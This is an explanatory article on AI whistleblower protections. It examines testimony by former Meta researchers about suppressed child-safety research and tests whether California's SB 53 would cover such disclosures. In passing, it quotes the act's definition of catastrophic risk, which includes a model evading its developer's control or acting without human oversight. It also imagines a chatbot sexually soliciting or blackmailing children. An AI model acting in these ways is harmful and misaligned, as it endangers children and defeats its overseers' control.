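# The 2025 Senate testimony of Meta's child-safety researchers and the scope of AI whistleblower laws

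## What do whistleblower laws protect, and how did Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar come forward?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger. Lawmakers writing these laws for artificial intelligence companies must decide whether to protect warnings of any serious harm or only warnings of catastrophe. A US Senate hearing about virtual reality headsets is relevant to that choice because its witnesses described harm that was serious but affected children one at a time.

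On 9 September 2025, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former Meta researchers, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in its virtual reality products. Twenty days later, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). If a danger breaks no law, the act's new provisions protect warnings about it only when it is catastrophic. In the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley complained that technology companies try to silence whistleblowers and pointed to his own bill to protect those in the AI industry. Sattizahn and Savage had left Meta before its push into generative AI, so their case can help test what the wording of AI whistleblower laws would cover, but it is not an example of such a law being applied.

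### The four tests

Retaliation is punishing a worker for reporting wrongdoing or danger, for example by dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. Whistleblower laws forbid it only if the report is a "protected disclosure", which depends on who speaks, which employer the report concerns, what it alleges and who receives it. A worker who fails any of a law's four tests has no claim under that law, however true or important the report is. These requirements vary widely, as four American statutes show.

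| Law | Who speaks | Which employer | What the report alleges | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower statute | Employees | Employers in the state | A breach of law or regulation | Government agencies, supervisors, public bodies holding an inquiry |
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants | Federal agencies | A breach of law, gross waste or abuse, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | Almost anyone, unless the material is legally secret |
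| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of the company or its contractors | Companies with publicly traded securities | Fraud on shareholders, some other federal frauds, or a breach of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Workers who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Any employer | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC |

All four require a reasonable belief. The worker must actually have believed the allegation, and a person with the same training and facts must have been able to reasonably believe it too. The worker does not need proof and remains protected after a reasonable mistake. This matters for research findings because two competent people can interpret the same slide differently.

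Most of the argument about AI concerns the column on what the report alleges. A statute that protects reports of dangers that break no law needs a threshold of seriousness, because it can't use a breach of law as the test. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that California's general statute, which they regard as the most important existing protection at the leading AI companies, covers only breaches of law. The federal civil service rule and a rule for railroad workers who report hazardous conditions go further. Bullock and Arnold argue that reports of danger should be protected because law trails technology. When the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, nobody could say with confidence whether it was legal, and the courts took until 2005 to settle the status of its successors.

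Bullock and Arnold also note that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, and that a law with no limits might let a disgruntled employee give them to a competitor. That risk is one reason to restrict who may receive a report. Because of these restrictions, a worker who goes to a newspaper usually has no protection.

### Haugen and the Instagram research

Frances Haugen joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2019. She worked as a product manager, first on a team that dealt with political misinformation and then on one that dealt with espionage. Before she left in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Besides children, the documents covered many other subjects, including hate speech, human trafficking, ethnic violence and the treatment of celebrity accounts.

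Haugen had no part in the research on teenagers. She told senators on 5 October 2021 that any employee could open the research reports, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). While she was still testifying, company spokesman Andy Stone issued a statement that she had "no direct knowledge of the topic" from her work, and Senator Marsha Blackburn read it aloud. That objection somewhat weakens Haugen's own commentary but does little to discredit the documents, which the company's researchers wrote. However, a law that protected only staff with a particular job might not have covered her.

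The best-known finding came from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal (2021), which broke the story from Haugen's documents, explained that the research covered girls who already experienced such issues. Many people repeated the figure without that condition. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, replied for the company that the figure meant one in three of the girls who reported body-image problems, "not one in three of all teenage girls". She added that for each of the other 11 issues on the slide, girls who struggled with the issue were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse.

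Raychoudhury is right about the denominator, which Senator Richard Blumenthal was still leaving out when he quoted "one in three girls" in 2025. Her second point is weaker, because a product can help more girls than it hurts on a given issue and still hurt a large minority, and a safety researcher would want to know about that minority.

Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 6% of American users and 13% of British users traced the desire to kill themselves to Instagram. According to Haugen's complaint to the SEC, 17% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made eating problems worse, and 13.5% said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. These figures are based on teenagers' own accounts of cause and effect, so they cannot establish that Instagram was the cause. Haugen also testified that company staff had run tests confirming that the recommendation algorithms could lead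 a user to content promoting anorexia.

Haugen leaked the documents to the Journal and filed complaints with the SEC, according to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021). The nonprofit Whistleblower Aid filed at least eight complaints on her behalf, Hendrix (2021) reported. She also gave documents to Congress, and Michigan Public (2021) reported that she had contacted state officials.

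### How a child-safety report became a securities complaint

No law in the table that covers private employers protects a report that a lawful product makes some teenage girls miserable. Haugen's lawyers therefore used the same documents to make a different allegation.

A publicly traded company may not mislead investors about matters important to the value of its shares. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, answered a question in Congress about children and mental health by saying that research showed social apps "can have positive mental-health benefits". In May Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". The Wall Street Journal compared both remarks with the company's internal research, and the complaint did the same. Just Security describes the complaint as a five-page document whose core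 claim is that Zuckerberg told Congress he did not believe the platform harmed children while the company had figures that suggested otherwise. Although the danger to children broke no clear law, the complaint could allege a breach of securities law on the theory that executives had wronged investors by telling the public something different from what they knew.

That made two statutes relevant. Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, lets an employee who suffers retaliation seek reinstatement and back pay. It protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors. Dodd-Frank, from 2010, offers double back pay and direct access to a court. It also set up a programme that pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their information, and Bullock and Arnold put the total so far at more than $2.2 billion.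 The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Haugen had done so, and her lawyer John Tye told CBS News that the Act protected her from lawsuits. That was an advocate's interpretation. The Act's text covers dismissal, demotion, threats and harassment at work, and Haugen had already left her job.

Under the reasonable-belief standard, Haugen would have needed to show only that someone in her position could reasonably have thought investors were misled. She would not have had to show that Zuckerberg lied or that the Wall Street Journal read every slide correctly.

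The route is still indirect, and it has gaps. It depends on executives having said something misleading, so the complaint would have been much weaker if Zuckerberg and Mosseri had said nothing about teenagers. Sarbanes-Oxley covers a company without publicly traded securities only if it works for a company that has them. Probably neither Act protected the leak to the Journal, since a federal appeals court held in 2011, in a case against Boeing, that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect disclosures to the press. The SEC, which received the complaint, exists to protect investors. It can fine a company for deceiving them, but it cannot order Meta to make Instagram safer.

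### Béjar's survey

Arturo Béjar ran the engineering group responsible for user safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as an independent consultant to Instagram's well-being team after his daughter and her friends repeatedly received unwanted sexual advances on the app. Over the next two years, he and his colleagues gathered better evidence of how often users had harmful experiences than Haugen's best-known slides contained.

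The team's survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), asked a random sample of users about problems they had experienced. A slide deck that later became a court exhibit describes the design (Instagram, 2024). Between 27 June and 8 July 2021, researchers asked each person about five problems chosen at random from a list of 22. Users could answer yes in the last seven days, yes but longer ago, or no. Anyone who reported a recent problem got follow-up questions about where it happened and who was behind it. The sample size printed in The Record is missing a digit but is evidently 238,000 users.

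Overall, 51.6% of respondents reported at least one problem in the previous week, as did 54.1% of those aged 13 to 15. The overall figure is hard to interpret because the 22 problems included annoyances, such as too many advertisements and an app that froze, as well as harms. It also leaves out problems that the survey did not cover. The answers on single issues are more useful. Of the unwanted sexual advances that users reported, 93.8% came from strangers and 68.6% involved direct messages.

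On 5 October 2021, Fortune (2023) noted, the same day that Haugen testified, Béjar emailed the results to Zuckerberg and other senior leaders. The Hill's *Former Meta staffer’s allegations renew calls for kids online safety bill* names the others as Mosseri, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and chief product officer Chris Cox. The email's figures for users aged 13 to 15, all for the previous seven days, were as follows:

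- 21.8% had been the target of bullying.
- 39.4% had felt worse about themselves after comparing themselves with others.
- 24.4% had received unwanted advances.

Béjar (2023) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* that the research team later cut the last figure to 13%. That is still about one young teenager in eight in a single week. The deck's rates for the other two are also lower than the email's. In the deck, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls in that age group were targets of bullying, and 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys reported negative comparison. The lower figures are safer to quote.

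According to the email, about 51% of users had a bad experience in a given week, 1% of those users reported the content, and 2% of the reports led to its removal. Out of 10,000 users, that is about 5,100 who had a bad experience, 51 who reported the content, and one who got it removed.

Béjar said that Sandberg expressed sympathy for his daughter, Mosseri asked for a meeting and Zuckerberg never replied. He testified that two years later he still could not find a way for a minor to flag an Instagram conversation as containing an unwanted sexual advance.

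Stone replied for Meta that the survey covered Instagram users worldwide and gave them no precise definition of an unwanted advance. Both statements are fair. The question, as printed in the deck, lets respondents decide what counts as an unwanted advance, which Béjar would say is the right way to ask. Meta preferred to cite prevalence, its estimate of how much of what users see breaks its rules, but Béjar argued that most of the distress came from things those rules didn't prohibit. During his first period at the company, well over 90% of the problems that users reported broke no company policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) gave the example of vulgar sexual messages to children, which did not necessarily violate Instagram's rules.

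Béjar's legal protection was less certain than Haugen's. He was a consultant, and a law that protects "employees" may not cover consultants. He took his warning to management and then to Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to both, but it would also have required him to allege something like fraud. His accusation that Meta misrepresented the harm in public might have met that requirement, but most of his testimony was about the harm itself, and he asked for new regulation to make companies measure and publish it. He also told the senators that he was retiring from the technology industry, so he had less to lose from retaliation than a mid-career researcher would.

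Haugen and Béjar described the same kind of harm, which reached a very large number of users separately, through private messages and what they saw on their phones, rather than in a single disaster. SB 53, by contrast, sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Meta's own researchers had measured the harm, though later whistleblowers say the company made such research harder to do after 2021. Apart from possible breaches of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before a company collects personal data from children under 13, the harm was not clearly illegal, so Haugen had to base her legal claim on the company's duties to its shareholders.

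## What did Sattizahn and Savage tell the Senate, and what does Meta answer?

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage joined Meta before Haugen's leak and left after it, so they could describe how the company's handling of its research had changed. They were user experience researchers, who interview and survey the people using a product and report to the teams that build it. Sattizahn, a neuroscientist by training, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024. He studied safety on Facebook Marketplace, then moved in early 2022 to Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets and software. Savage worked at Meta from 2019 to 2023. From 2022 she led research on children and teenagers using the headsets, and for a time was the only researcher doing it.

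Sattizahn and Savage were two of six whistleblowers. At the hearing, Sattizahn thanked Savage and four other colleagues, who were then anonymous. Two of those four still worked for Meta when the group submitted its disclosure on 14 May 2025, according to a letter from their lawyers that Grassley (2026) attached to one of his own letters to Meta. The group sent the disclosure to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025). Sattizahn wrote in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, his answers to senators, that it contained six sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

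No Meta witness testified, but the company gave its side to the Washington Post, which published the story the day before the hearing. Savage quoted those replies and disputed them one by one in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. Nobody cross-examined the two researchers, and some senators put the charges to them as leading questions, so their written evidence is often the better guide to what they allege.

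### How the alleged suppression worked

Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, called the system a "funnel of manipulation" and dated it to the months after Haugen's disclosures. Further details come from a U.S. Senate letter (2025) that ten senators sent to Zuckerberg a week after the hearing, citing the whistleblowers' declarations and exhibits. The alleged controls applied from the planning of a study to the circulation of its results:

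1. **Planning.** A lawyer assigned to the researcher approved or refused topics, questions and methods. Researchers could not ask teenagers anything that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.
2. **Data collection.** Lawyers monitored studies and could stop them. They also told researchers to have outside contractors hold the data, so that Meta could erase anything "too sensitive".
3. **Deletion.** Meta told researchers to destroy notes and recordings.
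4. **Reporting.** Lawyers softened findings or removed them. Meta told Sattizahn to present the harm he had found in its headsets as a problem of the whole industry.
5. **Circulation.** Meta closed off internal groups, so that researchers could no longer easily warn colleagues working on other products.

Meta told the Post that its lawyers advise on research but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies go ahead. It said the changes after Haugen's disclosures were meant to keep research accurate. Sattizahn replied that, with rare exceptions, lawyers edited the results of every report he published after those disclosures. Savage said lawyers edited her work and her colleagues' work, and decided who could read it. These accounts can't both be true, and comparing successive drafts of the reports would show whether lawyers edited the results.

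The documents support part of the charge. An internal notice explaining the changes told staff to weigh openness against "the risks that naturally stem from conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics". This wording sounds more like concern about leaks and lawsuits than about accuracy. In a 2023 exchange that Blumenthal read into the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher to word his questions so that participants "do not volunteer information about users under 13". Meta said the lawyer was keeping the study to its approved purpose, which did not include collecting information about children that young. Savage answered that older participants often mention a younger child who uses the headset, and that recording such remarks is normal practice.

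In another exchange in the same record, a lawyer offered to help reword a survey of parents to avoid a kind of answer Meta did not want, but advised that the researcher could not destroy the answers already collected. This supports the allegation that lawyers steered the questions, but it also suggests that they did not order deletion whenever a finding was awkward.

Meta also argued more broadly that the whistleblowers had "stitched together" a false story from a few examples. Spokeswoman Dani Lever said the company had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Andy Stone said Meta had approved nearly 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. Both witnesses replied that they had never alleged a blanket ban or a complete absence of research. Sattizahn said the six whistleblowers had carried out many of the studies Stone counted, and Savage pointed out that Meta could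 approve a study and then cancel it.

The number is evidence against any claim that Meta refused to learn about harm at all, but it cannot show whether lawyers removed the worst findings. To find out, an outsider would need to see the proposals, the refusals and the finished reports, which are roughly what the senators asked Meta to hand over.

### The German interviews

Meta resumed selling headsets in Germany in late 2022, after a two-year ban over its treatment of user data. Sattizahn's team went there to interview families. He testified that nobody told the team why it was doing the research, and that he believed the purpose was to have a study on file showing that the product was safe.

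During an interview in one home, a teenager said that strangers in VR had made sexual advances to his younger brother, who was under 10. According to Sattizahn's testimony in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Meta tried to stop the questioning, but the boys' mother was horrified and urged her son to go on. Afterwards Meta told the researchers to delete all their notes and recordings.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied this. It said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with privacy laws, which require companies to erase information they collect from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. The witnesses replied that the laws apply only when a researcher questions the child directly or collects identifying details, and that the mother had consented anyway.

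COPPA governs what online services collect from children, so it is a poor fit for an interview with a mother and her teenage son. The researchers' case is weaker under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, which covers information about any identifiable person, whoever supplies it. A recording made in the family's home could well identify the younger boy. But the rule as Meta states it has an exception for parental consent, and the GDPR does not cover anonymous findings. Meta could have erased the recording and kept an anonymous note of what the family had described. Sattizahn said the team did not discuss the incident again. If his account is right, the best evidence for it no longer exists, and the charge depends on the memories of the people who were in the room.

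### The survey of headset users

In January 2023 Sattizahn launched a survey of adults and minors who used Meta's headsets. Senator Alex Padilla summarised the results at the hearing, and Sattizahn agreed with the summary: nearly half of users had experienced harm, and one in ten had experienced severe harm such as racism or sexual misconduct. Sattizahn's written statement breaks down what appears to be the same research. Over the previous three weeks:

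| Reported experience | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Any harm | 44% |
| Rudeness | 39% |
| Someone entering their personal space | 19% |
| Racism | 17% |
| Physical sexual advances | 14% |

Women fared worse. Among them, 23% reported verbal sexual advances, against 9% of men.

These figures are the strongest numerical evidence in the case because they come from Meta's own research on its users. Still, the 44% includes people who experienced only rudeness, and the figures cover users of all ages, not just children. Klobuchar said that 36% of users reported unwanted sexual advances "every time or often". That is hard to reconcile with the 14% in the table or with the rate of sexual harassment and groping that Sattizahn recalled at the hearing, 10 to 20%. Her figure may describe a smaller group.

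The research also found that harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn wrote that a Meta lawyer then ordered him to remove every question about emotional or psychological harm from later surveys. When he objected, he said, the lawyer agreed that the order was "ridiculous" but told him to follow it. This allegation is one of the easier ones to check, since Meta could publish the questionnaires from before and after the alleged order.

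There is no comparable figure for children. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, said that bullying, sexual solicitation and exposure to adult material were not uncommon for children in VR, but that Meta would not let her measure how common they were. She based her account of these harms on what she had seen in the headset, what parents and teenagers told her in other studies, and public app reviews. At the hearing she went further, making an informed guess that any child in a social space in VR would encounter something very inappropriate.

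Some outside evidence is consistent with the testimony. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Hidden Harms* (2026) reprints a 2023 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group's researchers recorded 100 visits to popular areas of Horizon Worlds, Meta's main social VR app, when Meta restricted it to adults. They identified minors in 66 of the recordings and counted 19 incidents in which adults harassed or abused them. The researchers had to judge most ages by voice, and they chose busy areas, so the study is weak evidence about users as a whole.

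### Children under 13 and the cancelled age study

Savage testified that every time she used VR, most of the people she observed or met were "audibly under the age of 13". Senator Josh Hawley restated this as a claim that most of Meta's VR users are under 13, and she agreed. That claim goes well beyond what she observed, since children may gather in the social spaces she visited and nobody at the hearing produced a count of all users. Meta's internal research does support a narrower claim, that the company's age records were unreliable. According to one exhibit quoted in the U.S. Senate letter, 57.5% of teenagers lied about their age on the headsets.

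The ages matter because of COPPA. Savage argued that if Meta acknowledged its underage users, it would have to remove them, which would reduce the user numbers it reports to shareholders. In 2022 she proposed Project Horton, a study of better ways to establish users' ages. The chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, but the company then cancelled it. Savage testified that nobody explained why.

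Meta told the Post that research leaders at Reality Labs had dropped the project because the company was already developing parental controls and planning to ask users for their birth dates. Savage replied that Meta had released the parental controls before it approved the study, and that the study was meant to solve the problem of false birth dates. Her point about birth dates is persuasive, though a company might still decide that $1 million was too much to spend on a problem it hoped to reduce more cheaply.

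Sattizahn described a similar case in a sworn declaration that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed. On 8 April 2024 managers cancelled a study of how to protect users when Instagram content appeared in VR. A research director eventually told him they had cancelled it because it focused on children aged 10 to 12. Sattizahn replied that, according to the first lines of his research plan, those children would not see the content. He said he never got an answer. If the emails are as he describes them, the stated reason was wrong.

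Meanwhile, Meta lowered the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10 in an effort called Project Salsa. Sattizahn cited an internal presentation that described the change as an "alternative" response to FTC pressure to find and remove underage users, and that also mentioned growth and retention. The lower limit would allow many users who had been prohibited. Meta said it chose 10 to offer content suited to children's ages, and later removed users who gave their age as under 10. Savage answered that before the decision, Meta had studied whether the headset itself was suitable for younger children, but not whether the content was.

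Meta also pointed to its parental controls. Sattizahn recalled that between 2% and 10% of VR users had adopted them. Blackburn told the hearing that only 2% of parents used them, but the later Senate letter attributes that figure to a survey about Instagram. Savage added that parents often set up the headset in their own names, and an account with an adult's age does not trigger the protections for teenagers.

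The evidence about Zuckerberg is the weakest. In January 2024 he had told the same committee that Meta does not allow children under 13 and removes those it finds. When Hawley asked whether Zuckerberg knew that children under 13 were using the headsets, Sattizahn said "He would have to be" aware, and Savage said he could be unaware only if he had never used one. Both also thought that only Zuckerberg could have overruled the chief technology officer on Project Horton. These are reasonable inferences about how a company works, but neither witness pointed to a message or meeting in which Zuckerberg learned of the problem or cancelled the study. Sattizahn said this was because managers stopped recording, after 2021, that Zuckerberg had reviewed sensitive work. That may be true, but it doesn't establish what Zuckerberg knew.

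### The alleged retaliation

According to Grassley's account in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Sattizahn received a performance review in March 2023 saying that he exceeded expectations. That October he told his leadership that Meta was violating COPPA. Meta fired him about six months later.

A good review followed by a complaint and a dismissal is typical evidence in a retaliation case, but it is circumstantial. Six months is long enough for other causes to arise, and Grassley himself presented the retaliation as an allegation. In the replies that the witnesses quote, Meta discusses its research and products but gives no reason for the dismissal. Both researchers also testified that lawyers had threatened their jobs if they did not follow legal advice, though Savage did not say that Meta dismissed her.

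More dismissals followed the hearing. Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, the two whistleblowers who had stayed at Meta, had kept helping congressional staff anonymously. Meta told DeFriez in January 2026 that it was ending his job, and it dismissed Sevedge on 20 May. Their lawyers say in the letter Grassley published that both men had excellent reviews, that each was the only person on his team to lose his job at the time, and that Meta blamed a reorganisation.

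The lawyers' case depends on whether Meta knew who the two men were. They point out that the published declarations described the men's roles, that Meta tracks which employees open which files, and that the company twice tried to get the men's names from Sattizahn during a lawsuit. DeFriez had shared the Post's article on an internal message board, where human resources deleted it. His manager then told him that human resources had been monitoring him for seven months over his complaints about internal censorship. The letter is advocacy, but it gives specific dates and events that a court could test. Grassley asked Meta to respond by 5 August 2026.

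### Letters, regulators and courts

Ten senators wrote to Zuckerberg on 16 September 2025 and gave Meta until 15 October to produce its research on harm to young people, its research on users under 13 and its rules for reviewing studies. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley later raised the allegations again in a follow-up letter. The whistleblowers' lawyers did not mention any action by the SEC or the FTC when they wrote to the committee in July 2026.

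Sattizahn testified and was cross-examined in February 2026 before a jury in New Mexico, where the state's attorney general had sued Meta over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned the public that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said. In March the jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers and endangering children, and awarded the state $375 million. The verdict does not confirm what Sattizahn and Savage said about VR research, because the case was not about headsets and Sattizahn's testimony was only part of the evidence.

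In August 2026, Béjar was a central witness for a group of states in another child-safety trial against Meta (NPR, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). He testified that the culture Zuckerberg had created made it practically impossible to release features that addressed users' safety and well-being. By the end of that month, Meta had agreed to a settlement and introduced new safety features for teenagers. Martínez interviewed Sattizahn about whether the features would work (*Former Meta employee on company's settlement*, 2026).

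## Would a law limited to catastrophic AI risk have protected them?

Neither researcher could have relied on SB 53, because both had left Meta before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Asking whether it would have protected their disclosures means assuming it was in force while they worked there. The question is less hypothetical for their colleagues DeFriez and Sevedge, who lost their jobs after the act took effect in January 2026.

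### What SB 53 protects

The act's main whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, protects warnings that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. It also protects reports that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules. Older whistleblower laws use similar wording about danger, but the link to catastrophic risk makes this protection much narrower.

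The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a foundation model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

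- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and information that was already public in much the same form.

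Only a "covered employee" may give such a warning under the act. That means an employee whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes harm. The warning must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

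### Applying the conditions to the VR disclosures

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model that will use more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026. Meta has probably passed that threshold since then, given how fast the leading companies' training runs have grown, but developers do not have to publish their operation counts. The rest of this test assumes that Meta qualifies.

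Neither researcher would have been a "covered employee." LawAI thinks a court could read that term broadly, to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or narrowly, to include only staff who work on catastrophic risk. Someone who interviewed families about headsets would not qualify under either reading.

The disclosures also did not involve a foundation model. The strangers who harassed children in VR were people, and Meta's software only put them in contact with the children, so none of the three listed routes applies.

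An AI law would not be expected to cover headsets, so a fairer test is to suppose that Meta had put a chatbot built on a foundation model into its VR worlds, and that Savage had found it making sexual advances to children. The harm would then involve the technology the law covers, but sexual solicitation of a child is not one of the crimes it lists. The list would cover a chatbot that blackmailed children, because blackmail is extortion, but probably not one that groomed them, unless a court was willing to call its behaviour assault.

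The section does not define "serious injury", and a court might decide that anxiety or distress does not qualify. Even if the court counted every severe experience in Sattizahn's survey as a serious injury, the injuries would still have to come from a single incident.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a product has a million users and 10% of them suffer severe harm, each in a separate incident. The act does not allow separate incidents to be added together, so these 100,000 victims would not meet its threshold of more than 50 people. The same would be true of a million victims among ten million users. A single accident that seriously injured 51 people would meet the threshold.

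LawAI raises the same problem with deaths. A model could threaten hundreds of lives in different ways and at different times without creating a reportable catastrophic risk.

The disclosures fit the act better in terms of who received them. The SEC and the FTC are federal authorities, and Sattizahn had also complained to his own leadership. But as Luskin (2025) points out in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the act does not make clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

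Reporting a breach of the act itself would not have helped the researchers either. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but Meta's public statements about children in VR did not concern that kind of risk.

### How the protections narrowed

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have let a worker report that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", even if the employer had broken no law. It was also limited to very large harms, but its list of harms ended with a general category for other grave harms of comparable severity.

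Legislative staff wrote several analyses of SB 53, all titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Those by California's Senate Judiciary Committee in April and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July describe much wider protection than the version Newsom signed.

| Version | Who could warn of danger | Size of harm | Could separate harms add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or comparable harm | No single-incident rule |
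| SB 53, March 2025 | Employees, whatever their job | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | No single-incident rule |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Employees and contractors | As in March | Only within one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53 as signed | Covered employees | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | No |

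By 2 September, legislators had lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, which made the law slightly wider. The California Legislature's floor analysis of that day's version describes protection for both employees and contractors, but by 5 September the bill protected only covered employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis notes that the protections no longer applied to third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair explained that the bill had returned for another hearing because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor.

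It is unclear who asked for the cuts. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Wiener could not recall the details and that a spokesperson declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, told the outlet that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the exposure of proprietary information.

The bill was supposed to follow a June 2025 report that Newsom had commissioned from a panel of experts after the veto. The panel noted that a company can do something clearly risky, such as ignoring its own safety policy when it releases a model, without breaking any law. It therefore suggested that lawmakers "may consider" protecting a wider range of whistleblower reports. SB 53 partly follows this suggestion by protecting some warnings about lawful activity. The final text departs further from the panel's advice on whom to protect. According to the Public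 Press, the panel recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

These versions all dealt with AI models, so none would have covered the real VR disclosures. They differ on the hypothetical chatbot. The March version covered conduct by a model that would break any part of California's Penal Code requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which should include soliciting a child. Any employee could report it, and the analysis mentions no rule that the victims must come from one incident. If Savage had reason to believe that such a chatbot would seriously injure more than 100 children in total, the March version might well have protected her, but the version Newsom signed would not have.

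### Warnings before the harm

The Public Press also reported that SB 53 protects employees only when a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or when they predict a catastrophe. Its table comparing the act with other laws goes further and lists warnings given before harm occurs as "Not protected", but the statute does not support that entry.

The mistake comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve harm that has already happened, but the list determines which employees the law covers, based on their jobs. A different section covers what those employees may report, and it protects warnings of danger from a catastrophic *risk*. An engineer responsible for preventing the theft of model weights can therefore warn about a coming disaster before anyone is hurt. When the outlet asked Wiener whether the law protected reports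 made before the harm, he answered "I think it would be before or after", which is right for catastrophic dangers.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the burden, since SB 53 requires only reasonable cause to believe in the danger. But she is partly right, because for harm below the act's threshold, protection often comes too late to prevent it. An employee who expects a model to injure ten people has no protection under the act for warning about it. If the model does injure someone after its developer loses control of it, the developer normally has 15 days to report the incident to the state, and an employee may then report a failure to do so.

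### California's general whistleblower law

The disclosures would still have had some protection. SB 53 leaves in place section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of law. SB 53 also added to what they can report. For instance, any employee can now report that a developer has failed to follow its published safety framework. Ganz and Koch note in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that all employees of AI companies have some protection, but only selected ones may report catastrophic risks.

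If California law governed Sattizahn's job, his COPPA complaint to leadership would have fit section 1102.5 well. The section covers reports to managers, and evidence that Meta's age records were unreliable would have helped him show that his belief was reasonable.

The rules of proof would have helped too. Under California law, a worker must first show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The timing of Sattizahn's dismissal would not have guaranteed a win for him, but Meta would have needed a well-documented reason for the dismissal. The state's penalty is small, up to $10,000 per violation according to LawAI, so the main deterrent is the damages a worker might win in court.

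Section 1102.5 could also protect reports of violations other than those of COPPA. Misleading consumers about a product's safety can be illegal, and an employee who reasonably believed that Meta was hiding research to do so could report it as a breach of consumer law. The later New Mexico verdict against Meta makes this theory seem more plausible. Haugen made a similar argument in her complaint to the SEC, which alleged that the company had misled investors.

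### Which state's law?

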